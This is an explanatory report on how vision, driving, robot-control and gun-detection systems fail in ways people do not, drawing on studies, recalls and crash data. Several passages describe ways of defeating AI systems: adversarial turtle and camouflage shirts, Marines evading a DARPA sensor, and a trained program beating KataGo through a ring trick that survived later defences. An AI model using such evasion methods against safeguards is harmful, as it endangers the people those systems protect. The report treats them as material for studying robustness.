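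If one observer makes no errors while the other makes some, κ is 0. This makes κ less useful for studying the most blatant non-human errors. Nearly every attentive driver would avoid the utility pole in the Phoenix alley, so a test of such scenes would give a κ near 0 for any car that sometimes failed, regardless of how the car worked. For a safety check, counting the cases that the machine gets wrong and people get right is more informative.

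Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found that blurring a model's input could make it much more human-like without retraining. On a benchmark where people had seen each image for a fifth of a second, OpenCLIP, an image-and-text model, scored a κ of 0.28 with people. Slight blurring raised this to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. Almost every other model they tried also improved, until more blur made κ fall again.

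Wolff and colleagues think this is because the eye and the early stages of vision pass on little fine detail in so short a time, whereas a network receives every pixel. As evidence, they filtered the images using an existing formula for human sensitivity to detail, which nobody had tuned to raise κ, and got a κ of 0.365. If they are right, much of the apparent difference between human and machine vision comes from the information each receives rather than how each processes it. The result might be different for a guard who can study a camera image for several seconds. They did not test longer viewing, partly because people would then make too few mistakes for κ to be reliable.

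Some of the gain may also come from the measure itself, because κ can reach its highest values only when accuracies are similar, and blurring lowered the model's accuracy from 78 to 72 percent, the human average on the benchmark. The blurred model would also be no easier to supervise. It errs more like a person, so a person checking its work would miss more of its errors. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that, out of every 100 images, a person would share about 11 of the original model's 22 errors and about 15 of the blurred model's 28.

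## How machine vision goes wrong where human vision does not

Error consistency can show that a network and a person fail on different images, but not why. Much of the reason is that a network learns whatever separates the categories in its training images, which may be quite different from what a person would look for.

### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When position no longer indicated the answer, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to tell the objects apart by their position rather than their appearance.

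A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails when conditions change. Training doesn't discourage a shortcut, because the shortcut produces no errors to correct. "Star-shaped" and "top right or bottom left" both gave the right answer for every training picture, and testing on pictures from the same collection wouldn't show which rule the system had learned.

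Real photographs contain many cues that a network can use as shortcuts. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can score well on cows by detecting grass, and then fail on a cow on a beach. Networks have also labelled empty green hills as a herd of grazing sheep. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there. People also recognise an object faster in its usual setting, but a missing or unusual background affects their answers much less.

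The best-known claim about shortcuts is that image-recognition networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, while ResNet-50, then a standard network, chose it 22.1 percent of the time. The researchers then trained the same design on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the answer, and its figure rose to 81 percent. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training images.

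In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute what the earlier experiment measured. They point out that the borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. Both choices favoured the original result. They instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each observer kept.

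| Observer | Accuracy kept with texture smoothed away | Accuracy kept with small pieces of the picture shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 95% | 76% |

The older network's performance dropped most when shuffling broke up small shapes, so it seems to have relied more on local shape than on texture. Modern training closed much of the gap with people, and CLIP came closest. The results also depend on the kind of image, since networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied on texture much more than those trained on everyday photographs.

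Kim, Lee and colleagues add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that people often cannot recognise what the 2018 pictures are made of. They also show that the usual score does not reflect how much a model recognises, since a model that identifies 8 percent of the shapes and 2 percent of the textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80 and 20 percent. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds a preference for texture in standard networks, and a weaker one in networks whose training included language. But it relies on similar conflicting pictures, so Burgert and colleagues' work is better evidence about what the networks use.

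Recent models can still rely on the background to identify an object. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives the example of a CLIP model that identified a water ouzel, a river bird, from the water around it. Not every odd mistake comes from the background, though. In another example from the paper, a model mistook a jaguar for a cheetah even though it was using the animal itself. *Causal-HalBench* (2025) found that models that answer questions about pictures tend, to varying degrees, to report absent objects that usually accompany the ones in view. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces such errors to training photographs in which the same objects repeatedly appear in the same settings.

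A model that recognizes a familiar object can also report the object's usual details instead of the ones in the picture. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five leading models pictures of well-known things with a small change, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models identified the unaltered things and counted their features correctly every time, but their average accuracy on the altered pictures was 17 percent. They were right about only 1 percent of birds with a third leg. Masking the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the surroundings helped to trigger the usual answer.

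*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 16 models on 554 pairs of images. The models averaged 91.6 percent on normal objects and 49.5 percent on altered ones, such as a rabbit with four ears. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9 to 47.5 percent. People scored 97.5 percent on the altered images, but that score used the majority vote of 25 people per image, and a single person would probably do somewhat worse.

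In 77 percent of their errors, the models gave exactly the normal number, so poor counting does not explain the gap. They had mostly recognised the rabbit and given the number of ears that rabbits have. They did this more often when a part was missing than when there was an extra one, which is a problem for inspection cameras that have to detect missing parts. Alzahrani and colleagues ran most of the tests with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off, but switching it on in four models added only 3.8 points on average. Warning the models that some images had been altered added 4.3 points.

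### Distribution shift

Even without an obvious shortcut, a network can fail because the world differs from its training data, a difference called distribution shift. A test by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) became a popular example after the defence analyst Paul Scharre described it in his book *Four Battlegrounds*.

DARPA was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad of soldiers. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of the sensor to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch the robot carrying the sensor without being detected, and the system detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two others hid under a cardboard box, giggling all the way, and another held a stripped fir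 tree in front of him as he walked.

The system had learned what a walking person looked like. A somersaulting Marine has the same limbs and uniform but a very different outline and movement. A human sentry has probably never seen anyone somersault towards a guard post either, but would recognise a person doing something strange. The sentry would also find a moving cardboard box suspicious, even without knowing what was under it.

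Scharre heard the story from Phil Root, a DARPA official. The published account gives no detection rate for Marines who walked up normally, so it is hard to know how good the system was. The Marines also had an unusual advantage, because they had supplied the training data and could guess what was missing from it. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not represent what AI could do even in 2023.

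In 2026 Russian forces in Ukraine began painting trucks with bold black and white stripes, apparently to defeat image recognition on Ukrainian drones. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, the engineer Todd Humphreys says that a person can easily recognize the striped vehicles, but that a classifier would need retraining on thousands of pictures of them. The Russians could then change the pattern. These are expert opinions, and neither side has published figures on whether the paint works.

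Making a classifier recognise a wider range of things is not always a solution. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy told RFE/RL that engineers who train a targeting system on military buses do not want it to put school buses in the same category. A system that recognised anything vaguely truck-like would identify a truck despite the stripes, but it would also put more civilian vehicles at risk.

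Training general image-recognition networks on huge collections of pictures from the web has removed many of the older differences between training and test pictures. Li and colleagues note that blurred and noisy pictures used to be unfamiliar to networks but are common online, so they had to invent new distortions. One large model recognised 99.8 percent of undistorted pictures, but only 45.2 percent of those rebuilt as mosaics and 24.6 percent of those covered in stickers. After training on more than 336,000 pictures with the new distortions, it recognised 80.6 percent of the mosaics and 67.4 percent of those with stickers. The distorted pictures therefore contained enough information for the model to recognise most of them, but it had not previously learned to use that information.

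These distortions are hard for people too, and the best models now match or beat the best volunteers on them. People no longer reliably outperform large models under distribution shift, but the same can't be assumed of a small detector with six days of training data.

### High confidence on unfamiliar input

A person who sees something unrecognisable can say so. A standard classifier has no such option, because its last step divides a fixed total of 100 percent among the categories it knows. The network first computes a score z for each category. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

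pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Suppose a classifier has only three categories, person, car and dog, and receives a picture of television static. The static happens to produce scores of 6 for person, 1 for car and 0 for dog. The exponentials of these scores are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1. The classifier therefore assigns "person" a probability of 403.4 / 407.1, or 99 percent.

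Now suppose the scores are much lower, at −4, −9 and −10, as they might be if the picture resembled none of the categories. The probability of "person" is still 99 percent, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. The figure means that the picture fits "person" far better than "car" or "dog", and it can be high even when the picture fits none of them.

This arithmetic shows that a classifier can assign 99 percent to a meaningless image, but not how often it will. That depends on the scores, and a network that gave three equal scores to an image of static would report 33 percent for each category. In a milder, real example, Geirhos and colleagues gave ResNet-50 a patch of elephant skin with no animal in view, and it assigned 81.4 percent to "Indian elephant". That is a sensible guess about the skin, but it assigned most of the remainder to a kind of lemur and to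 the black swan.

In the study by Burgert and colleagues, people could click a button marked "not clear" when they couldn't recognise a picture. The networks had no such option, so the researchers counted a network's answer as correct only if its probability was above 50 percent. This threshold helps when a network spreads its probability across many labels, but the answer "person" for the static would still pass.

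A "none of these" category helps mainly with things that resemble the examples engineers put in it. Some detectors instead score each category separately, so an unfamiliar object can score low on all of them. The detector then doesn't have to pick a category, but on a security camera a low score means no alert. The DARPA sensor presumably failed this way, and a guard would have had no sign of a problem unless a separate monitor was checking for unfamiliar input.

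Recent models that answer in words can reply that they don't recognise something, but they still generate each word from a softmax over the possible next words. They will produce that reply to a strange picture only if training has made it more probable than a confident guess.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is designed to make a network give the wrong answer. It may contain a change too faint for a person to see, or a printed pattern in plain view. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article in *The Economist*, describes a plastic turtle made at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2017. The pattern on its shell led a computer to classify it as a rifle, though a person would see a turtle with an odd shell. In another project, researchers caused a Tesla's driving software to steer into the oncoming lane by putting stickers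 on the road, which a person would have recognized as stickers.

Faint changes to an image can matter because a network takes in so many numbers. A colour picture only 224 pixels on each side contains about 150,000 of them, and tiny changes to many of these can add up to a large change in a score. Networks also learn from fine patterns that people barely see. Geirhos and colleagues explain in their paper on shortcuts that such patterns can help tell categories apart in the training data. Someone who alters these patterns can change the network's answer while leaving everything that a person relies on intact.

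The problem persists. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes watching a printed shirt confuse such cameras. One demonstration does not show how many cameras are vulnerable, and any particular pattern may stop working once pictures of it enter the training data, as Infobae expects for the striped trucks.

Accuracy on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to this risk. If a camera misses only one person in 10,000 but a printed shirt reliably causes a miss, an intruder can wear the shirt. Likewise, the Marines only needed to find a weakness in the DARPA sensor that they could reproduce, even if it was rare.

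### When the same error repeats

The spiral puzzles in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* are a good test of whether a model's mistakes are random. Each puzzle shows a single spiral line with eight dots of different colours, and the model has to list the colours in order along the line. The line never crosses itself, and the picture has no familiar objects to guess from. The puzzles get harder only because the spiral is wound more tightly. Ten people also did the puzzles and had 20 seconds for each.

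| Observer | Loose spiral | Medium spiral | Tight spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 91.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 69.3% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 50.3% | 8.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | 87.0% | 13.3% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.3% | 14.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A person tracing a tight spiral follows the line, but the most common error for every model except Gemini was to leave the line after a correct dot and jump straight outward to the dot beside it on the next turn. Extra reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on tight spirals by 55.5 points, but most of the other models gained little. Models also switched lines on metro maps and in photographs of tangled cables.

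Eight dots can appear in 40,320 different orders, so random answers would almost never match. Yet when two runs of a model both failed on the same picture, their wrong answers were identical 42 to 74 percent of the time. Much of the error must therefore come from how the model processes that picture.

An error is more dangerous when a whole fleet can make it at once. Suppose 1,000 driverless cars run the same software, and each has a 1 percent chance per day of making a mistake that leaves it stranded. If the mistakes are independent, about ten cars are stranded each day, and almost never more than 25. But if the mistake is caused by a condition that all the cars meet on the same one day in a hundred, such as unusual weather, all 1,000 are stranded that day and none on the other 99. The daily average is the same, but a company that can send staff to ten cars may be unable to help a thousand.

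Failures are easier to test for when they repeat. If a system fails at random on 1 percent of attempts at a scene, a tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure. If it always fails on a certain scene, one attempt is enough, and another after a software update will show whether the repair worked. The hard part is thinking of the right scene. The spiral study made this easier by changing one thing at a time, and the Marines found several failures in a day by trying to beat the system.

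### Errors that people make and machines do not

Machines do not have lapses of attention like those of a distracted driver or a tired guard, and they can also do better than people when a picture is hard to see. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the best model was far more accurate than the best volunteer when stickers or geometric shapes covered the object, or when a checkerboard of light and dark squares disrupted the lighting. People and the best models did about equally well on mosaics and on pictures broken up by digital glitches or vertical lines, though people beat every model when the lines were most severe.

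In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look different in size because one is surrounded by large circles and the other by small ones. Vo and colleagues showed models six well-known illusions, half in the original form and half altered so that the correct answer was reversed, for instance by making the two circles differ in size. A program that measures the circles in pixels would get both versions right, but the models scored no better than chance and tended to give the famous answer to both. That answer is right for every original and wrong for every altered version, so always giving it would score 50 percent. People misjudge the original because of how it looks, whereas the models seem to have learned the answer to the original and to repeat it when the image has changed.

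## How driving and robot-control software goes wrong

A driving system can recognise everything in view and still do the wrong thing, because it can wrongly predict what other road users will do or put the wrong aim first.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended on an arm, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo approached such a bus in Atlanta from a side street. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which opened the regulator's investigation, the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and went down the road past the stop arm on the other side.

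Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had a feature that stopped them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

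The fault came from combining the feature with a change to the prediction software. Neither looks dangerous by itself, because the feature had been in the cars before without causing this behaviour, and engineers change prediction software all the time. A test of either part alone could easily have missed the fault. A person waiting behind a stop arm knows that the bus has stopped on purpose.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in such incidents. The company installed new software in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and its safety board decided on 2 December to issue a formal recall. Waymo knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

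School districts counted more incidents. Austin's district had recorded 19 since the start of the school year, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In one, a student who had just passed in front of the car was still crossing the road. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Atlanta's schools reported six cases since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The August release can't have caused any earlier incidents, so the cars may have had more than one fault.

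Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November software had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. A year later NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after every car had the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

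Both sides' figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The fault was on the road for about two months, while the regulator could count incidents from almost a year afterwards. If the cars illegally passed ten buses a month before the fix and three a month during eight months of school after it, more than half of the incidents would fall after the fix, even though it had cut the rate by 70 percent. Waymo's figure may miss violations because a car can pass a stopped bus without anyone issuing a citation, as happened in the first incident that Waymo traced to the fault. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run. The number of violations per stopped bus encountered would be better evidence than either figure.

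### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

At least one of the later incidents had a different cause. On the clear morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a two-way street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used video to reconstruct the scene in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

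An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus from behind. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. While it waited, a fourth car went by in the lane beside it. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, followed by the car behind it. Six vehicles had now passed the bus, five of them driven by people.

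Five people also drove past the stopped school bus, which complicates the idea that passing it was a non-human error. This doesn't mean the bus was hard to recognise. Some of the drivers may not have been paying attention, or may have thought the law didn't apply on their side of the road, and others may have been impatient. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass stopped school buses before it decided on the December recall.

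Whether an error is one that people would not make depends on the reason for the act as well as the act itself. Hardly any attentive driver would wait for a school bus and then drive past its stop arm as a courtesy to it, so the autumn fault was a non-human error even though it resulted in an ordinary traffic offence. The January case is harder to classify. The car stopped when other drivers did not, sent a reasonable query to a human assistant, and received a wrong answer. An attentive driver in the car would not have needed to ask, but it was the assistant's mistake that sent the car past the bus. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant gave that answer.

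### The Tempe crash

Human backup had failed with much worse results in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road away from any crossing. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car, and the NTSB's 2019 report is still one of the most detailed public accounts of how such software fails.

The sensors on Uber's self-driving car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough to stop. The software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions and predicted her path afresh, so it never detected that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact,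 but then delayed braking for one second. Uber's engineers had added that delay because false alarms kept making the car brake hard unnecessarily.

The test driver was supposed to step in when the software failed, but she was watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. Uber later removed the delay and made the software keep an object's history when its label changed.

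A later Waymo fault also involved losing sight of something. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that one of the company's cars followed a police officer's directions at a junction, then had a collision after something briefly hid the officer. A human driver told to wait by an officer keeps waiting when a van passes between them. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November 2026 and filed a recall two weeks later.

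### Floods, closed lanes and shared faults

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo in San Antonio detected floodwater but drove into it, and the water swept the car into a creek. All 3,791 cars in the fleet could have made the same mistake, and Waymo recalled them.

The company had no quick way to correct the decision itself. It told NHTSA that it was still developing a final remedy and had meanwhile used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads when flooding was likely. These measures protect a car only if someone anticipates the flood. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). A Waymo drove into a flooded street and sat there for about an hour. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, the roads flooded before the National Weather Service issued any warning, which is one of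 the signals the company uses to prepare its fleet.

Making the cars stop for any water would cause other problems. A Waymo in Austin had already blocked a lane because of a small puddle.

Several Waymos have also made the same mistake at freeway roadworks on the same day. On 19 April 2026 five in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones. On 18 May seven more, in the San Francisco Bay Area, drove between the cones closing a lane and into the works. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that in the May incidents the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The second explanation resembles the school-bus fault, in which the software also put a reasonable aim ahead of a more important one.

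Waymo updated 3,871 vehicles in June and returned them to freeways, but its cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The company then restricted where they could drive, but three days later three more drove through lanes that road crews had coned off (Infobae, 2026, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*). None of these 11 incidents caused a collision. California still barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and a state spokesperson called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides across the country and recalled all 4,488 of its cars, though it still had no software fix.

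Shared software lets the same fault repeat across a fleet, but it also makes repairs quick. Waymo needed only 12 days to change how every car behaved around school buses, whereas Austin's human drivers cannot all be corrected with an update. However, an update had also spread the school-bus fault to the whole fleet, and the June repair did not keep the cars out of closed lanes.

### Crash rates

Over the same years, Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. The best independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. IIHS found that, per mile, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police and 81 percent fewer crashes with injuries.

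The researchers spent most of their effort making the crash figures for driverless cars and human drivers comparable. Self-driving companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the regulator, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant records, then judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each remaining crash. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless miles.

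The result depends partly on those judgements. It also covers only Waymo, because the other companies do not publish their mileage. With 64 crashes, chance could move the 68 percent to anywhere between roughly 59 and 75 percent. The rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but Waymo had only begun limited service there in 2024 and the sample was small, so the cars there could be either safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

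The IIHS data end in 2024, before the software release that caused the school-bus fault. Waymo is the main source for later data. It reports that, over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo equates the 95 percent reduction to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

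Some of the local results are much less certain. Waymo (2026) reports no serious-injury crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, compared with 1.2 expected from human drivers. Average human drivers would also have had none over that distance about 30 percent of the time. Waymo's lower rates of airbag and injury crashes in the city are better evidence, because those crashes are common enough for the difference to be statistically significant. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. An older version of Waymo's data page describes the human benchmarks as covering surface streets, so such comparisons would be little evidence of how the cars handle roadworks on a freeway.

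The low crash rate and the strange errors are compatible because the errors are rare per mile and have seldom caused a crash. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, or about 18 million in the nine weeks when its software had the school-bus fault. It received twelve citations over that period, or one every 1.5 million miles, a distance that would take a typical American driver more than a century to cover. At the rates IIHS found, human drivers would have had about 72 police-reportable crashes over the 18 million miles, and Waymo's cars about 23. A collision during one of the school-bus violations would have raised Waymo's total to about 24.

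The cars also avoid the crashes that people have most often. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles, found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with injuries were 96 percent less frequent than for human drivers. It found no type of crash that was significantly more common for Waymo.

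A crash rate per mile averages over everything a car meets, but a parent at a bus stop in Austin needs to know how likely the next Waymo is to wait for the children. A fleet could fail to wait for one stopped school bus in 50 and still have an excellent crash rate, because stopped school buses make up a tiny part of the driving.

### How small errors compound

The Waymo faults came from particular errors in prediction or priorities. Control software can also fail when errors that would each be harmless alone build up, and systems that learn by imitation are especially prone to this. In imitation learning, engineers record an expert at work and train a network to choose the expert's action in each recorded situation.

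Suppose a network learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. One slightly wrong command takes the car a little to the left. The recordings contain hardly any examples of how to steer from there, so the next command is more likely to be wrong, and the car drifts further and further from anything in its training data. A photo classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabeling one picture doesn't change the next picture.

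In 2010 the roboticists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how much this can cost. Let ε be the chance of a wrong action in a situation that the expert would have met, and T the number of decisions in the task. In the worst case the network never recovers from its first mistake, so a mistake at the first decision spoils all T of them, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong decisions is then at most

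ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows in proportion to εT². If the network can instead correct each mistake at the next decision, the expected number is only εT. The table assumes ten decisions a second and a one in 10,000 chance of error at each.

| Length of drive | Decisions (T) | Expected wrong decisions if the car recovers at once | If it never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
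| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 0.1 | 48 |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 | 0.3 | 408 |

The average of 408 combines two very different outcomes. About three-quarters of drives would go perfectly, and in the rest the car would leave its lane at some point and not return. A short test would rarely reveal the problem.

The remedy is to collect examples of recovery. In 2011 Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a method called DAgger, in which the network drives and an expert then labels each situation it got into with the right action. The engineers add these examples to the training data, retrain the network and repeat. Because the training data now include situations caused by the network's own mistakes, the total error falls to the order of εT, provided that no single mistake is too hard to correct. Letting a half-trained car make mistakes on a real road is dangerous, so engineers have also produced recovery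 examples artificially. Nvidia did this in 2016 by mounting extra cameras on the left and right of a car. Their pictures looked as if the car had drifted, and the engineers paired each with the steering needed to return.

The squared growth is a worst case, and researchers still disagree about how much it matters. In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra proved that ordinary imitation can avoid this growth under certain conditions if engineers use a suitable measure of error in training. But in 2025 Max Simchowitz and colleagues proved that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles and joint movements, a simple imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that tends to settle after a disturbance. Many robots now plan a short burst of movement at a time, which reduces the number of separate decisions.

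### Robots in rearranged scenes

A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Developers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate, and by 2025 the best ones succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. But the test scenes were nearly the same as those in the training demonstrations.

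In October 2025, two groups of researchers changed the scenes used to test robot-control models. One group's benchmark, LIBERO-PRO, replaced or moved objects, reworded the instructions or altered the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90 percent scored zero in some of these conditions. When the researchers swapped the target for an irrelevant object, the robot still made grasping motions, and its behavior did not change when they replaced the instruction with scrambled text.

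The second benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, varied seven features separately, including lighting, camera position and the robot's starting posture. Modest changes to the camera position or starting posture cut the success rate from 95 percent to below 30 percent. Rewording the instruction made little difference, but only because the models largely ignored it.

These robots seem to have learned a set of movements for each scene, a form of the shortcut learning that also affects image classifiers. In many of the standard tests, a network can identify the task from the picture alone, so training did not penalise it for ignoring the words. Compounding error may explain some of the sensitivity to starting posture, since the demonstrations don't show a robot how to recover from an unfamiliar position. A person who could put a bowl on a plate could also do it from a different chair, and would stop if the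 bowl were missing.

Both tests were simulations, and the models had seen only about 50 demonstrations of each task, so the results are better evidence about narrow training than about what such models could learn. LIBERO-Plus reports much better results after training a model on more varied demonstrations. The models are also a year old, but a score of 95 percent on familiar scenes still doesn't rule out almost complete failure on slightly different ones.

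### Go programs that lose to bad players

More skill does not necessarily remove such weaknesses. By 2022 the program KataGo played the board game Go far better than any human. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The second program won more than 97 percent of its games even when KataGo played at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could beat the second program.

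The attacking program mainly let KataGo build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounded the ring. KataGo evaluated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, though a competent human player would have noticed the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top program.

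KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but both copies had the same blind spot, so they rarely attacked each other's rings and the program got very little practice against this threat. The results show that good average performance can hide a weakness, but they apply only partly to driving, because the adversary played a very large number of games to find that weakness, whereas most road users are not trying to trap a driverless car.

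KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them, usually with another version of the ring.

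## Automated surveillance: rare threats and frequent false alarms

A gun detector in a school spends nearly all its time analyzing scenes with no gun in them, so almost every alert it sends is a false alarm, even if the detector is very accurate.

### From camera to police

Several American companies, including Omnilert and ZeroEyes, sell software that searches footage from a building's existing security cameras for visible guns. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the software takes still frames from the video, and a neural network labels the objects in each one, such as a dog, a person or a possible gun. Omnilert's version searches for people and the objects around them, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The network scores each possible gun, and if the score passes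 a threshold, the software sends the picture to a person.

The network often has to identify a gun from a small patch of pixels. If someone 170 centimetres tall takes up 170 pixels of a frame's height, a 20-centimetre handgun is only 20 pixels long, and a hand hides part of it. Checking several frames in a row removes some chance errors, but a phone mistaken for a gun in one frame will look much the same in the next if it is held at the same angle.

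At ZeroEyes, reviewers' screens stay blank until the software finds a possible gun, so reviewers do not have to watch live video for long periods, which people do badly. But it supposedly takes less than five seconds to go from taking the picture to sending officers, which leaves a reviewer very little time to look. Omnilert's staff also check pictures before passing them on. In Baltimore County, Maryland, the school district's own safety staff then check them again and either cancel the alert or validate it and call the police.

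### Thousands of false alerts for each gun

How many alerts are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common guns are in what the cameras see. Let N be the number of cameras, f the false alerts per camera per year, g the number of guns that come into view per year, and d the share of those that the software detects. The chance that a given alert shows a real gun is then

P = gd / (gd + Nf)

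Baltimore County's schools have 9,500 cameras, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of a report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. The other figures here are illustrative. Suppose each camera produces one false alert every 1,000 days, so that f, the number of false alerts per camera per year, is 0.365. The district would get 9.5 false alerts a day, or about 3,470 a year. If one gun a year came into view and the software detected it, P, the share of alerts that are true, would be about 0.03 percent.

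Yet the software in this example is extremely accurate. If it examines one frame per second, it raises a false alert once in 86 million frames. Software ten times better would still produce about 347 false alerts for each gun.

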